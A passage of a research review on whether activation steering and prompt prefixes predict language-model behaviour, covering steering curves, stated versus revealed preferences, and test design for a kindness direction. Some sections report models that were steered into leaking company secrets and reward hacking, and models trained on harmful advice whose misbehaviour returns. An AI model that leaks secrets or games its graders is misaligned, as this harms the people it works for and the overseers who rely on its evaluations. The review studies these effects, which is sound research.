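Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, found a good deal of asymmetry between the effects of opposite cues. They gave five families of models choices between two groups of people, such as which to save from death, and added a short cue favouring one group or the other. In one extreme case, a single sentence about what a thoughtful assistant would favour raised DeepSeek's rate of choosing one group from 47% to 95%, and the opposite sentence lowered it to 2%.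 The increase was slightly larger in percentage points, but the decrease was larger in log odds, at roughly 3.8 against 3.1.

Across the test about saving lives and another about stereotypes, responses to the two cues were unequal in around 40% of the conditions with no detectable initial preference, even when measured in log odds. The strength of the initial preference explained only about 16% of the variation in asymmetry. In the life-saving test, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue. Blandfort and colleagues did not measure activations, so these cues may or may not have moved the model's internal state in the intended direction. Their cues also named the intended answer, unlike a general remark about kindness.

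A direction's label can also wrongly suggest that steering forwards and backwards will have opposite effects. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) adapted an experiment in which people write about feeling grateful and then answer questions about their feelings. Llama-3.1-8B answered as 100 simulated people. Instead of writing first, it was steered with a direction taken from human texts about gratitude, with texts about morning routines as the contrast. Steering with strength 2.5 clearly raised the score for feeling uplifted, but −2.5 had no reliable effect on any measure.

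That is less surprising given that the opposite end of this direction is a morning routine, not ingratitude. Fan contrasted texts about lacking control with texts about having it, so the two ends were opposites. Steering towards having control then raised the simulated people's sense of control by 0.45 standard deviations of the within-person differences. If behaviour stays flat when the shift is negative, this therefore counts against the link only if the contrasting texts express the opposite of the value. For a kindness direction, those texts would need to be cruel, not just neutral.

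### When the dose is too high

Measured steering curves often fall after their peak instead of levelling off like an S-shaped curve. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. On average, the target trait rose at low strengths, peaked and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout. The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (r = −0.045).

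Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the collapse. For example, two prompts might produce the states (2, 1) and (1, −2), which are at right angles. Adding 100 times the direction (0.6, 0.8) turns them into (62, 81) and (61, 78). After the model rescales them to length 1, they are about (0.61, 0.79) and (0.62, 0.79), so the later layers receive nearly the same input for both prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the strength grows without limit, the model's raw scores approach values that do not depend on the prompt. In their simplified model, steering is useful at low strengths because the damage to prediction grows with the square of the strength, while the change in the log odds grows in proportion to it.

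Their theory predicts an S-shaped curve for the target concept as a whole, even though most individual words related to it become more likely and then less likely. Tests on real models mostly matched this prediction, except where the output consisted largely of punctuation. Bigelow and colleagues found a similar limit at high steering strengths, where the models answered at chance however many examples the prompt contained.

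In Yap's agent, the shape of the curve differed between steering directions. Moderate steering towards tool use made performance worse, while strong steering produced a stable new pattern of behaviour. Other directions gave a smooth rise followed by a collapse, or only suppressed what the agent normally did. Neither the probe's accuracy nor the length of the vector predicted which shape would appear.

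Broken text can also mislead the analysis. At Fan's highest strength, only 72% of the answers in the gratitude test and 77% in the control test were usable, so the top of each curve describes only those answers. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in ordinary chats with steering in tool-using agents. In one model, the agents' response was almost complete at strength 30 but had vanished at 43, where the output had collapsed. An S-curve fitted to all the points put the agents' midpoint 20.4 units above the midpoint for chats, but when the midpoint was taken as the point where each response first crossed halfway, the agents' was 3.6 units below. Pinto excluded this case, which would otherwise have been the largest positive shift in the study.

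Comparing effects at a single strength can also mislead. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in agents was 7% of the effect in chats at one strength and 111% at another. Both figures are correct, but neither is enough to tell which setting responds more in general.

### How long a shift lasts

Researchers usually measure a prefix's shift at the end of the prompt, but the behaviour may unfold over hundreds of tokens. The shift could fade before it affects the behaviour, or the first few words it influences could be enough to sustain the effect.

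Huang and Liu show that the effect of an internal edit can persist after the edit is removed. They removed the edit before the model processed the digit 1, so the visible text was the same with and without it, but the next digit still changed. Copying stored activations between the edited and unedited runs confirmed that these activations carried the effect.

Over longer stretches, the text already generated probably influences behaviour more than any lasting shift in internal state. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) compared the internal states that two prompts produced when the same words followed both. The difference shrank roughly as a power of the number of tokens. For example, if it were inversely proportional to the square root of that number, a tenth of the first token's difference would remain after 100 tokens. In normal use, however, different words follow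 each prompt, and they stay in the context. A kind opening sentence makes another kind sentence more likely. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that brief steering at the start can affect text written after the steering has stopped, but left open whether a lasting internal state or the text is responsible.

The timing of a cue can matter more than the size of its first effect. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*) inserted the word "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in Olmo-3-7B's solutions to maths problems. Wherever they put it, the model's state at first became more like its state when reading step-by-step reasoning. When the cue was in the first or second paragraph, this change lasted through the next 128 tokens and accuracy was 69–71%, compared with 38% without the cue. When it was in paragraphs three to six, the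 change was brief and accuracy fell to 23–30%.

A projection taken just after the word would have predicted an improvement in every case. The lasting shift may be a result of better reasoning rather than its cause, since once a model starts to reason carefully, the rest of its answer is conditioned on that careful text. Either way, a short-lived shift predicts a long answer poorly. Even explicit instructions weaken over whole conversations. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models playing a character drifted back towards their default behaviour, especially when they had a task to complete. The curve relating shift to behaviour may therefore be flatter by the tenth answer than it was for the first.

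### When does a flat curve count against the link?

These explanations make it easy to excuse a null result. If nothing changed, one can say the dose was below the threshold. If the text became incoherent, one can say the dose was too high, and if the score started high, that it had little room to rise. Each of these happens, but a claim makes no prediction if its defenders can choose any of them after seeing the result.

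The threshold explanation can be tested by measuring the margin. If answers stay the same only because the margin has not yet reached zero, the margin should already be moving. In Huang and Liu's second prompt, it fell by 0.36 while the answer stayed at 17. A flat margin would rule out this kind of threshold as the explanation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly note that sampling can miss a rise in the probability of words that remain too rare to appear. Where a developer hides the model's probabilities, researchers can choose prompts that the model answers each way about half the time, since the answers to these are the most sensitive to a small change in the margin.

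A flat curve is strong evidence against the link when the behaviour had room to change, the doses covered the range in which the text stays coherent, and the sample was large enough to detect the predicted effect. One case in the captioning study comes close to this. Without steering, the model never described a drawing of a young or old woman as either young or old. Steering changed what it wrote about her hair and hat, so the intervention affected the text, but neither "young" nor "old" appeared at any strength before fluency suffered. The probability of those words might still have risen undetected, but an effect that appears only after the text breaks down would not help anyone control captions.

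Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering in phi-4-mini. They suggest that this model may represent the relevant beliefs in a non-linear way, that their steering vectors may have been poor, or that the model may not represent some of the personas at all. Until someone tests these explanations, the result counts as a failed prediction, because the formula did not identify phi-4-mini as an exception beforehand.

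Psychologists tested an excuse of this kind by repeating the hostility experiment with no hostile sentences instead of a low dose of them, and still found no significant effect.

### Predicting the curve in advance

A useful prediction would fix the numbers before anyone tests the prefixes. Suppose a pilot study finds that each unit of projection on a kindness direction adds 0.5 to the log odds of a kind answer. For a new prompt with log odds b and a prefix that shifts the projection by s, the forecast is

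log odds = b + 0.5s

The table gives the resulting probability of a kind answer for three prompts that start at different levels.

| Shift in projection | Prompt that starts at 10% | Prompt that starts at 50% | Prompt that starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.9% | 26.9% | 87.5% |
| +2 | 23.2% | 73.1% | 98.1% |
| +4 | 45.1% | 88.1% | 99.3% |

This forecast allows for ceilings and for unequal changes in the two directions, but it can still fail. If the middle prompt stays at 50% after a shift of +4, about 20 answers per condition should be enough to show that the forecast is wrong. If shifts of +2 and +4 both take it to 73%, prefixes have an average effect, but the size of the shift does not predict how large that effect is. The researcher would also need to state in advance the largest shift to which the forecast applies, how far into the answer it should hold, and the location of any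 threshold it assumes.

Predicting only the direction of a change is much easier than predicting its size. Huang and Liu recorded predictions of direction before running one part of their study, and 70 of 72 held, while the other two effects were too small to call. But at one of the two places they edited, a control edit of matched size also moved the margin in the predicted direction in 20 of 36 tests. The real edit stood out because its effect was about ten times as large. Pinto registered a method for the harder task of forecasting how far a model's curve would move between chats and agents. The method failed on new data, and Pinto reported the failure instead of adjusting the method to fit.

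## Did the model act differently, or only sound different?

A forecast of how many kind answers a prefix will produce depends on what counts as kind. Suppose a model reads "Every person deserves care" and then has to divide $100 with a stranger. It may write more warmly, agree more strongly that sharing is good, earn a higher rating from an AI judge, or give more money. Researchers call all of these behaviour, but a representation shift may predict one and not another. The table ranks five outcomes from least to most revealing of what the model would do.

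| Outcome | Example | Why it can change on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | The answer uses the word "kind" more often | The model may echo the prefix |
| Stated value | The model agrees that sharing matters | Agreeing commits it to nothing |
| AI judge's rating | A judge gives the answer 80 out of 100 for altruism | Warm wording may sway the judge |
| Choice in a game | The model gives away $50 | The money is imaginary |
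| Action in a longer task | An agent in charge of a budget makes the payment | The agent's skill with its tools also affects the result |

The ranking makes sense only if all five measure the same trait. A warm tone may be better evidence of kindness than a move in a card game that has little to do with kindness.

### Money in six games

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) recorded several of these outcomes for one model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They built an altruism direction at layer 20 from Qwen's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, much as Karny and colleagues built their empathy direction. Five prefixes called for altruism and five for self-interest.

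Qwen then played six games. In the Dictator Game, it receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. In the Apology Game, it has already cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back. Qwen gave a decision and a short justification each time. Sun and Zhang sampled 50 responses per game across eleven conditions (ten prefixes and no prefix). For each response, they averaged the projection on the altruism direction over all tokens. They also had GPT-4.1-mini rate the response's altruism from 0 to 100 and extract the decision.

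The altruistic prefixes raised both the projection and the rating. Neither increase is surprising, because the prefixes were plain instructions, such as to put other people's needs first, and were apparently the same ones used to produce the direction. Sun and Zhang say that altruistic prefixes also led the model to give more in the Dictator Game, but they report dollar amounts only for steering.

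The self-interested prefixes produced projections and ratings similar to those with no prefix. Sun and Zhang suggest that Qwen may already be selfish by default, or that selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism. The prefixes may also have been too mild. One allowed for helping others when that required little sacrifice, which describes a player who gives away $15. Other chatbots have responded to stronger cues. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), models played trust games, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. ChatGPT-4 in a selfish role sent 23% of its money in a single round, and a selfish Claude returned almost nothing.

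Steering changed Qwen's decisions as well as its language. In the Dictator Game, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to as much as $55 at a strength of 3. Qwen's use of the word "kind" rose from 0.02 to 1.1 times per response. Steering in the negative direction made Qwen slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but its gifts grew again at strengths below that.

In the Apology Game, ratings tripled as the strength rose from 0 to 5, while the sum offered rose by only half. Comparing proportional increases probably exaggerates the gap. For example, a rating that went from 20 to 60 would triple and an offer that went from $60 to $90 would rise by half, but the gains would be 40 and 30 points on scales that both end at 100. A strength of 5 is also outside the range that Sun and Zhang mostly rely on, because at that strength the responses become less coherent and the stated reasons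 stop matching the choices.

The ratings and the choices conflicted more clearly for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness direction in the same way and tested it in eight scenarios, most of which involved a player who had behaved badly. Steering towards forgiveness raised the ratings in every game, but the choices became less forgiving in several of them. After a betrayal in the Trust Game, the strongly steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and send more.

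Some of these choices don't clearly show a lack of forgiveness. In one game, Qwen had to choose between a partner who had returned a fair share in eight of ten earlier games and one who had done so in two. Picking the more reliable partner is prudent and needn't mean holding a grudge. Choices in the punishment game are harder to explain as prudence. Qwen could pay $5 to take $15 from a player who had taken too much, and a forgiving player has no reason to pay. Steering Qwen towards forgiveness made it less forgiving in this game too.

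Sun and Zhang also built a direction for expecting altruism from others. Steering along this direction had a larger effect on Qwen's predictions of what the other player would give than steering along the altruism direction did. A prefix such as "Most people are generous" could therefore change what a model expects from others without making the model itself give more.

### Reading the answer instead of predicting it

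Sun and Zhang could not have used the projection in the games study to forecast Qwen's decisions, because they averaged it over the response. Each token that a model writes becomes part of its input, and the activation at that position partly represents the token. So a response full of words like "kind" and "helping" tends to have a high projection on an altruism direction, whatever led the model to write them.

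Suppose a model answers the same prompt twice and, because sampling is random, gives $80 the first time and nothing the second. The activation at the end of the prompt is identical in both runs. The projection averaged over the answer will probably be higher for the $80 answer, because the text is different. Over many such runs, the projection would correlate with generosity even though the model began every answer in the same state.

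The same problem inflates the shift that a prefix appears to cause. Let P(p, y) be the projection averaged over the tokens of an answer y when the model processes it after prefix p and the prompt. Write y₁ for the answer the model gives with the prefix, y₀ for its answer without the prefix, and ∅ for no prefix. The measured shift then has two parts:

P(p, y₁) − P(∅, y₀) = [P(p, y₁) − P(∅, y₁)] + [P(∅, y₁) − P(∅, y₀)]

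The first bracket compares the same answer with and without the prefix in front. The second compares two different answers, both without the prefix, so it reflects only the difference in their text. Suppose the projection is 9 with the prefix and 3 without it. If the researcher feeds the first answer back to the model without the prefix and gets 8, then 5 of the 6 points come from the change in the answer's text. Sun and Zhang report only the sum of the two brackets.

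Averaging over answers is a reasonable way to build a direction, but not a way to predict those same answers. *Persona Matters* (2026) computed vectors from the prompt's tokens, the answer's tokens and the last prompt token, and used the answer's tokens in its experiments. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) measured how personas moved a model along empathy directions by averaging over its replies to 200 people seeking support. Those shifts can't be used as predictions of the replies because they were computed from them.

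To predict an answer, a reading of the model's activations must be taken before the answer begins. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the last prompt token for this reason. However, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that activations from generated tokens captured the content of a prompt better than those from the prompt itself, scoring 0.410 compared with 0.184 on its measure. Still, He and Jiralerspong cite probes that predicted an answer's structure, hallucination risk or correctness before the model began to write.

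If a model has to reply with one word, its final-layer activation at the last prompt token already determines the probability of every possible reply, so a probe there is reading the answer one step early. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* warns of a similar problem with longer answers, where a probe placed just before the model mentions an option may detect the coming mention and not the final decision. It recommends training a second probe to predict the next mention at the same position, then checking whether any signal for the final answer remains.

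### What models report about themselves

Asking a model about its values takes even less work than measuring its activations. Economists call such answers stated preferences, and they call the choices people make when it matters revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with the decisions they make in specific situations.

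In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models two questionnaires designed for people, one on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and extraversion, and one on self-regulation. They then tested the models for risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the risk test, a model was told that good cards earned rewards and bad ones brought penalties, and it decided how many of 32 cards to turn over.

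About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, well above the 5% expected by chance, so the questionnaires may contain some information about behaviour. But 52% of those significant associations ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% that guessing would give, so a high score for agreeableness does not seem to mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

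The study also tested prefixes that told models to take on a personality. The researchers used a model's scores to predict whether it had been told to be agreeable. In one analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received this instruction by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95), while the same increase in its sycophancy score multiplied them by only 1.03 (0.03, p = 0.67). Across three wordings of the instruction, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was significant at least once, so the instruction may have had a small effect on sycophancy. An instruction to show self-regulation also changed the self-ratings but had no detectable effect on the card game.

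However, these tasks may not measure the traits. The sycophancy test measured whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. An agreeable person can be pleasant and still stick to a moral judgement, so the instruction could have made the models more agreeable without making them sycophantic.

A follow-up by much of the same team, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), addresses a related objection, that broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviour even in people. The researchers therefore asked 11 models about the particular behaviour they were going to test, such as whether the models intended to turn over cards carefully. The correlations below are between these reports and the models' behaviour in the same conversation and in a separate one.

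| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Asking models about the specific behaviour gave an average of 0.40 across the first three tasks in the same conversation, similar to results in people, while the best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. But on social bias, models gave more stereotyped answers when they reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, which the team had expected from research on people. Including this task lowers the average to 0.25.

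When a model answers the questionnaire and does the task in the same conversation, the questionnaire acts as a prefix to the task. Sycophancy with the questionnaire in the conversation was unrelated to sycophancy without it (r = −0.02), even though the self-reports were fairly stable (0.59), so the questions apparently changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more consistent in 75% of cases but did not restore the link in any model that had lost it.

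### Stated values and chosen actions

Other studies compare the values a model states with the actions it chooses. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models on 56 values in 132 scenarios, each of which paired one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work or religion. For each of the 7,392 combinations of value and scenario, the models said whether they agreed with the value and, in a separate prompt, chose between an action meant to express it and one meant to oppose it. A language model wrote the 14,784 actions.

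The choice contradicted the statement in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. For comparison, if a model disagreed 25% of the time in both tasks but the answers were unrelated, they would conflict in 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of cases. The study's average alignment scores, between 0.18 and 0.56, look worse because they measure how well the two tasks match on the rarer answer, "disagree". GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18 even though 81% of its answers matched. The "actions" were also short first-person descriptions, such as making health-care decisions for the whole family, so choosing between two of them is closer to filling in a second questionnaire than to acting.

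In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) found that 24 models rated their own altruism at 5.65 on a seven-point scale, which Andric converts to 77.5%, but chose the altruistic option only 65.6% of the time across 17 scenarios. Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism. But the 12-point difference has no clear meaning, because agreeing fairly strongly with altruistic statements is not the same as predicting an altruistic choice 77.5% of the time. The correlation between self-ratings and choices across models, which is more informative, was 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66). Reliably detecting a correlation of that size would take about 58 models.

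The choices were also extreme. In one, the model had to say whether a friend with $100 should keep all of it or donate all of it. In a pilot study that offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time. Andric acknowledges that asking models to advise a friend measures whether they recommend altruism, not whether they are altruistic themselves.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) replaced multiple choice with written advice. For each of 4,941 situations, GPT-4o stated which of ten values it should encourage, then wrote the advice. An AI judge identified the values in that advice. Agreement between the stated values and those in the advice was 0.45, on a scale where random labels scored about 0.30 and a perfect match would score 1. Asking GPT-4o to reason first lowered the score to 0.42. On a sample of about 500 situations, reasoning also lowered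 the score for Llama and Qwen models but raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Advice that never mentioned a value was scored as neutral on it, so a model that endorsed security could be marked as inconsistent for giving sensible, short advice that left security out. The judge also agreed with human labels less than two people agreed with each other (0.62 compared with 0.75 to 0.81). So even a perfectly consistent model would probably score below 1.

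How closely a model's stated values match its choices can depend on which answers it is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. Letting it answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons raised this to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences then counted. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

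Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own ranking of the values into its system prompt. This prefix did not reliably make the model's choices match its ranking, and in Claude models it made the two agree less. The length of the list may be part of the reason. The researchers cite earlier work in which a similar prompt improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six.

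### Choices with consequences

A better test is to have models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) did this with 20 models, and some of the choices were between shorter and longer versions of the same task. Gilg and colleagues' preference study also used choices between tasks as its outcome, which is one reason its results are stronger evidence than a change in tone. But choices between tasks are weak evidence of kindness. In a test of kindness, helping someone would need to require a sacrifice, such as extra work for an agent that has other goals to meet.

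Researchers can combine such outcomes with measurements of the model's activations taken before it acts. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Esakkiraja and colleagues, who used a model's activations, recorded before it generated any text, to predict whether it would call a tool. They also reversed some of these decisions by steering. A program can count tool calls without a judge, so warm language can't inflate the result. The same approach could test a kindness prefix if the tool did something for another person.

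## How should a test of the link be designed?

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a fair test of whether the state a prompt produces predicts what a model does. Kwon and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice, always under a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. Models trained this way mostly behave well without that prompt, but other prompts can bring the bad behaviour back. The researchers tried a range of system prompts and measured, for each one, how often the model misbehaved and how closely its state at the last prompt token resembled its average state in training. The rank correlation between these two measures was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion one. Similarity of wording to the original prompt, as judged by a separate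 text encoder, had lower correlations with misbehaviour, at 0.67 and 0.51.

Much of this design is worth copying. The researchers count each prompt as one data point, read the model's state before it answers, and use different questions to read the state and to measure behaviour. But they picked the prompts by hand, and they point out that a correlation doesn't show that the state produces the behaviour. Their text encoder also only compared wordings and hadn't been trained to predict misbehaviour. Suppose a team wants to close these gaps and test whether a shift along a kindness direction predicts, and produces, kinder choices.

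### A choice that costs something

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) includes a task that can serve as a template for measuring the behavioural outcome. A model chooses between a guaranteed 50 units of play money and a gamble with equal chances of winning a different amount or nothing. Varying the amount in the gamble shows where the model switches from one option to the other.

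To test kindness, the team could give the model a task and 100 credits to spend on hints. Another agent, stuck on its own task, asks for some of the credits. The model answers "give" or "keep", and a program carries out the decision, so giving leaves the model with fewer hints. The larger the request, the more the model gives up by being kind. In each of 40 stories, the team adjusts the size of the request until the model is about equally likely to give or keep without a prefix, because a small influence changes the probability of giving most at that point.

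The outcome is the log odds of "give", computed from the model's raw scores for the two words and averaged over both orders of naming them. To check that the one-word answers match what the model does, the team also runs some stories as full tasks, in which transferring the credits requires a tool call.

The team needs evidence that this outcome can change at all. If a plain instruction to share, even at a cost, leaves the log odds unchanged, a null result for subtler prefixes would be uninformative. Aamir and Bin Adil ran a similar check on their method for finding a capitulation direction. It perfectly separated conversations with and without an objection in all eight models, so a broken method doesn't explain why it found no usable capitulation direction in the small ones.

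### A direction that means one thing

A direction labelled as one idea can also capture another. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* built a direction for Qwen3.6-27B from pairs of prompts that named either a script or a person as the grader. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to do harm in several test scenarios. A reader objected in a comment that the pairs varied two things, because the script checked whether answers were correct while the person rated their quality. The reader wrote prompts for all four combinations of grader and criterion.

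| | Grader checks correctness | Grader rates quality |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | MC | MQ |
| Human | HC | HQ |

If each label also stands for the average activation under that kind of prompt, the two ideas have separate directions:

evaluator = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

Each formula changes one factor and averages over the other. Their sum is MC − HQ, the comparison that the original pairs made. The original direction had a cosine of 0.66 with the evaluator direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction, so "automated grader" described only part of it, probably the smaller part.

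The reader removed the overlap between the two and steered with what was left of each. The table shows results at steering strengths of −0.1 and +0.1. Leaking is the share of runs in which the model leaked a company's secrets. The reward-hacking gap measures how far the model pursued the stated grading rule at the expense of quality.

| Direction | Leaking at −0.1 | Leaking at +0.1 | Reward-hacking gap at −0.1 | Reward-hacking gap at +0.1 |
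|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 88% | 13 | 23 |
| Evaluator only | 72% | 72% | 12 | 23 |
| Criterion only | 50% | 92% | 18 | 15 |
| Random | 78% | 62% | 18 | 17 |

Leaking changed with the criterion and reward hacking changed with the evaluator, so one label had covered two effects. The reader called the work rushed. The leaking rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 runs each and a margin of error of roughly 18 points on any difference between them. The criterion changed leaking by 42 points, well outside that margin. At a strength of 0.3, however, the random direction changed leaking from 94% to 48%, so a single random control at that strength isn't enough to determine what a labelled direction adds.

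A kindness direction could easily mix kind acts with warm wording. The team therefore collects four sorts of text: kind acts in warm words (KW), kind acts in plain words (KP), unkind acts in warm words (UW) and unkind acts in plain words (UP). Ordinary contrasting examples tend to set KW against UP. The team uses

kindness = [(KW − UW) + (KP − UP)] / 2

and scales the result to unit length to get d. If the texts are the model's own answers, the direction also has a connection to what the model does. Refitting d without each source of examples shows whether it depends on any one of them. When Gilg and colleagues did this with their five collections of tasks, the new directions had cosines of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original.

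The layer should also be chosen on separate data from the data used to test the link. Kwon and colleagues compared layers on held-out prompts and took the one with the highest correlation, which is safe only if the correlations they report come from other prompts. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing the layer it reads using only the training data, then testing it on examples that played no part in the choice. The team uses a pilot study to choose the layers it later steers.

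### Writing the plan down

Before testing any of the main prefixes, the team publishes the direction, layers, stories, rules for excluding garbled answers, and predicted curve. A public plan makes it harder to leave out disappointing results, a practice that made weak priming effects look strong.

Such a plan is useful only if its predictions can fail. Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that, in models of every size, objections would turn correct answers wrong at a higher rate than they turned wrong answers correct. The ratio of the two rates fell from 5.0 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.7 in the largest, and they reported that their prediction had failed. They also listed each departure from the plan. The plan should also specify numerical precision, because running one model at lower precision changed about one in ten of their labels.

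### Many prefixes, not many answers

The team collects 220 prefixes, half readable and half unreadable, with each half spread evenly over the range of shifts. If the unreadable prefixes produced all the largest shifts, the team couldn't separate the effect of the shift from the effect of gibberish. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes a search that can produce both kinds of prefix. It looks for text that moves the model's state along any chosen direction and keeps the best results at each level of fluency, so the team can pick texts that differ in readability but produce similar shifts.

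For each prefix, the team averages the shift over 20 neutral prompts that involve no choice, and measures giving in the 40 stories. If both measurements came from the same prompts, a high projection might only reflect that the model is about to write the word "give".

Varying the wording matters because a single wording can mislead. In an earlier study, Aamir and Bin Adil used one sentence for each type of objection, and emotional objections overturned Llama-1B's answers much more often than simple ones (odds ratio 4.0). With five wordings of each type, the ratio was 0.86, not detectably different from 1.

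For the same reason, the prefix is the unit of analysis. Suppose that prefixes raise or lower giving by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to their shifts. A team tests eight prefixes and samples 1,000 answers with each, so the sampling error in each prefix's rate is only about 1.6 points. If the team treats the 8,000 answers as independent, it assumes that the eight rates would be almost equal if the shift had no effect. It can then mistake a chance match between the rates and the shifts for a real link. It will find a significant link about 55% of the time, although none exists. With 10,000 answers per prefix, this rises to about 85%, because the extra answers reduce the sampling error but not the differences between prefixes.

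Treating the eight prefixes as eight data points solves this problem but exposes how little they can show. A correlation across eight points has to exceed about 0.71 to reach p < 0.05. If the true correlation is 0.3, the study will get there only about one time in ten. The number of prefixes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r is approximately

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r)]² + 3

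where artanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. For r = 0.3, this is 0.31, and n is 85.

That figure assumes that each prefix's effect is measured exactly, which is nearly true with the raw scores. When researchers have to sample answers instead, noise weakens the correlation. If the effects again have a standard deviation of 5 points and the model gives the measured answer about half the time, sampling 100 answers per prefix reduces a true correlation of 0.3 to an observed 0.21. The study then needs 172 prefixes, or 17,200 answers. With 1,000 answers per prefix, it needs only 94 prefixes but 94,000 answers. When the number of answers is limited, researchers therefore gain more from adding prefixes than from sampling more answers to each.

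### What else could explain the result

A kind prefix differs from no prefix in much more than its shift along d. Any mention of helping might draw the model's attention to the other agent. The team can test this by giving each readable prefix a partner on the same topic with the opposite value, such as "Nobody deserves care" for "Every person deserves care". If the partners have opposite shifts but raise giving equally, the topic rather than kindness explains the increase.

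Individual words might also set a gentle mood in any order. Shuffling each prefix once tests this poorly, because the shift and the extra giving may both disappear. Twenty shuffles of each prefix are more informative, since they contain the same words but produce a range of shifts. If giving increases with the shift across those twenty, word choice can't explain the increase. If giving stays equally high whatever the shift, the words probably explain it. This test works best with ordinary text, because optimised strings are so fragile that most shuffles might produce hardly any shift.

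Another possibility is that any large disturbance makes the model more generous. To test this, the team needs neutral prefixes that move the state as far as the kind prefixes do, measured by |h(p + x) − h(x)|, but hardly at all along d. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) shows why a baseline with no intervention is not enough. It steered four models away from outdated facts and towards current ones. The intended direction scored 0.29 to 0.62 on its measure of recovery, but random directions of the same size scored 0.18 to 0.31. A comparison only with no steering would have credited the intended direction with gains that random directions can also produce.

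Tests of unreadable prefixes also need a control that Steering Arena lacked, because the search might produce generosity whichever direction it targets. The team draws 19 random directions and runs the same search on each, until the strings move the state as far along their own direction as the kindness strings move it along d. It also matches the number of tokens. If targeting kindness rather than a random direction makes no difference, the kindness strings have a 1 in 20 chance of raising giving more than all 19 other sets. Some random directions may be very hard to move along because activations barely vary in them. Differences between the activations for unrelated texts are more suitable directions.

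### Could the text alone predict it?

A program that reads only the words of a prefix might predict giving as well as the shift does. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) offers a fair way to compare text with activations. It trains its text-only predictors and activation probes on the same stories, cuts the text off at the same character for both, and evaluates them on the same test. The text predictors use 3,072 numbers per text, so that the activations don't do better just because they contain many more numbers. The paper concludes that activations have an advantage only if they significantly outperform both of its main text predictors, after correcting for the two comparisons.

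Activations don't always improve predictions by much. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, they improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. They improved predictions of whether a model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points. The paper attributes this to refusal being the model's own decision, which its state must therefore encode. Giving is also the model's decision, which is some reason to expect an advantage here. But *Why2Speak* found that probes on a model's state before it reasoned were only modestly better than word counts at predicting whether it would intervene, while probes on its state after reasoning were much better.

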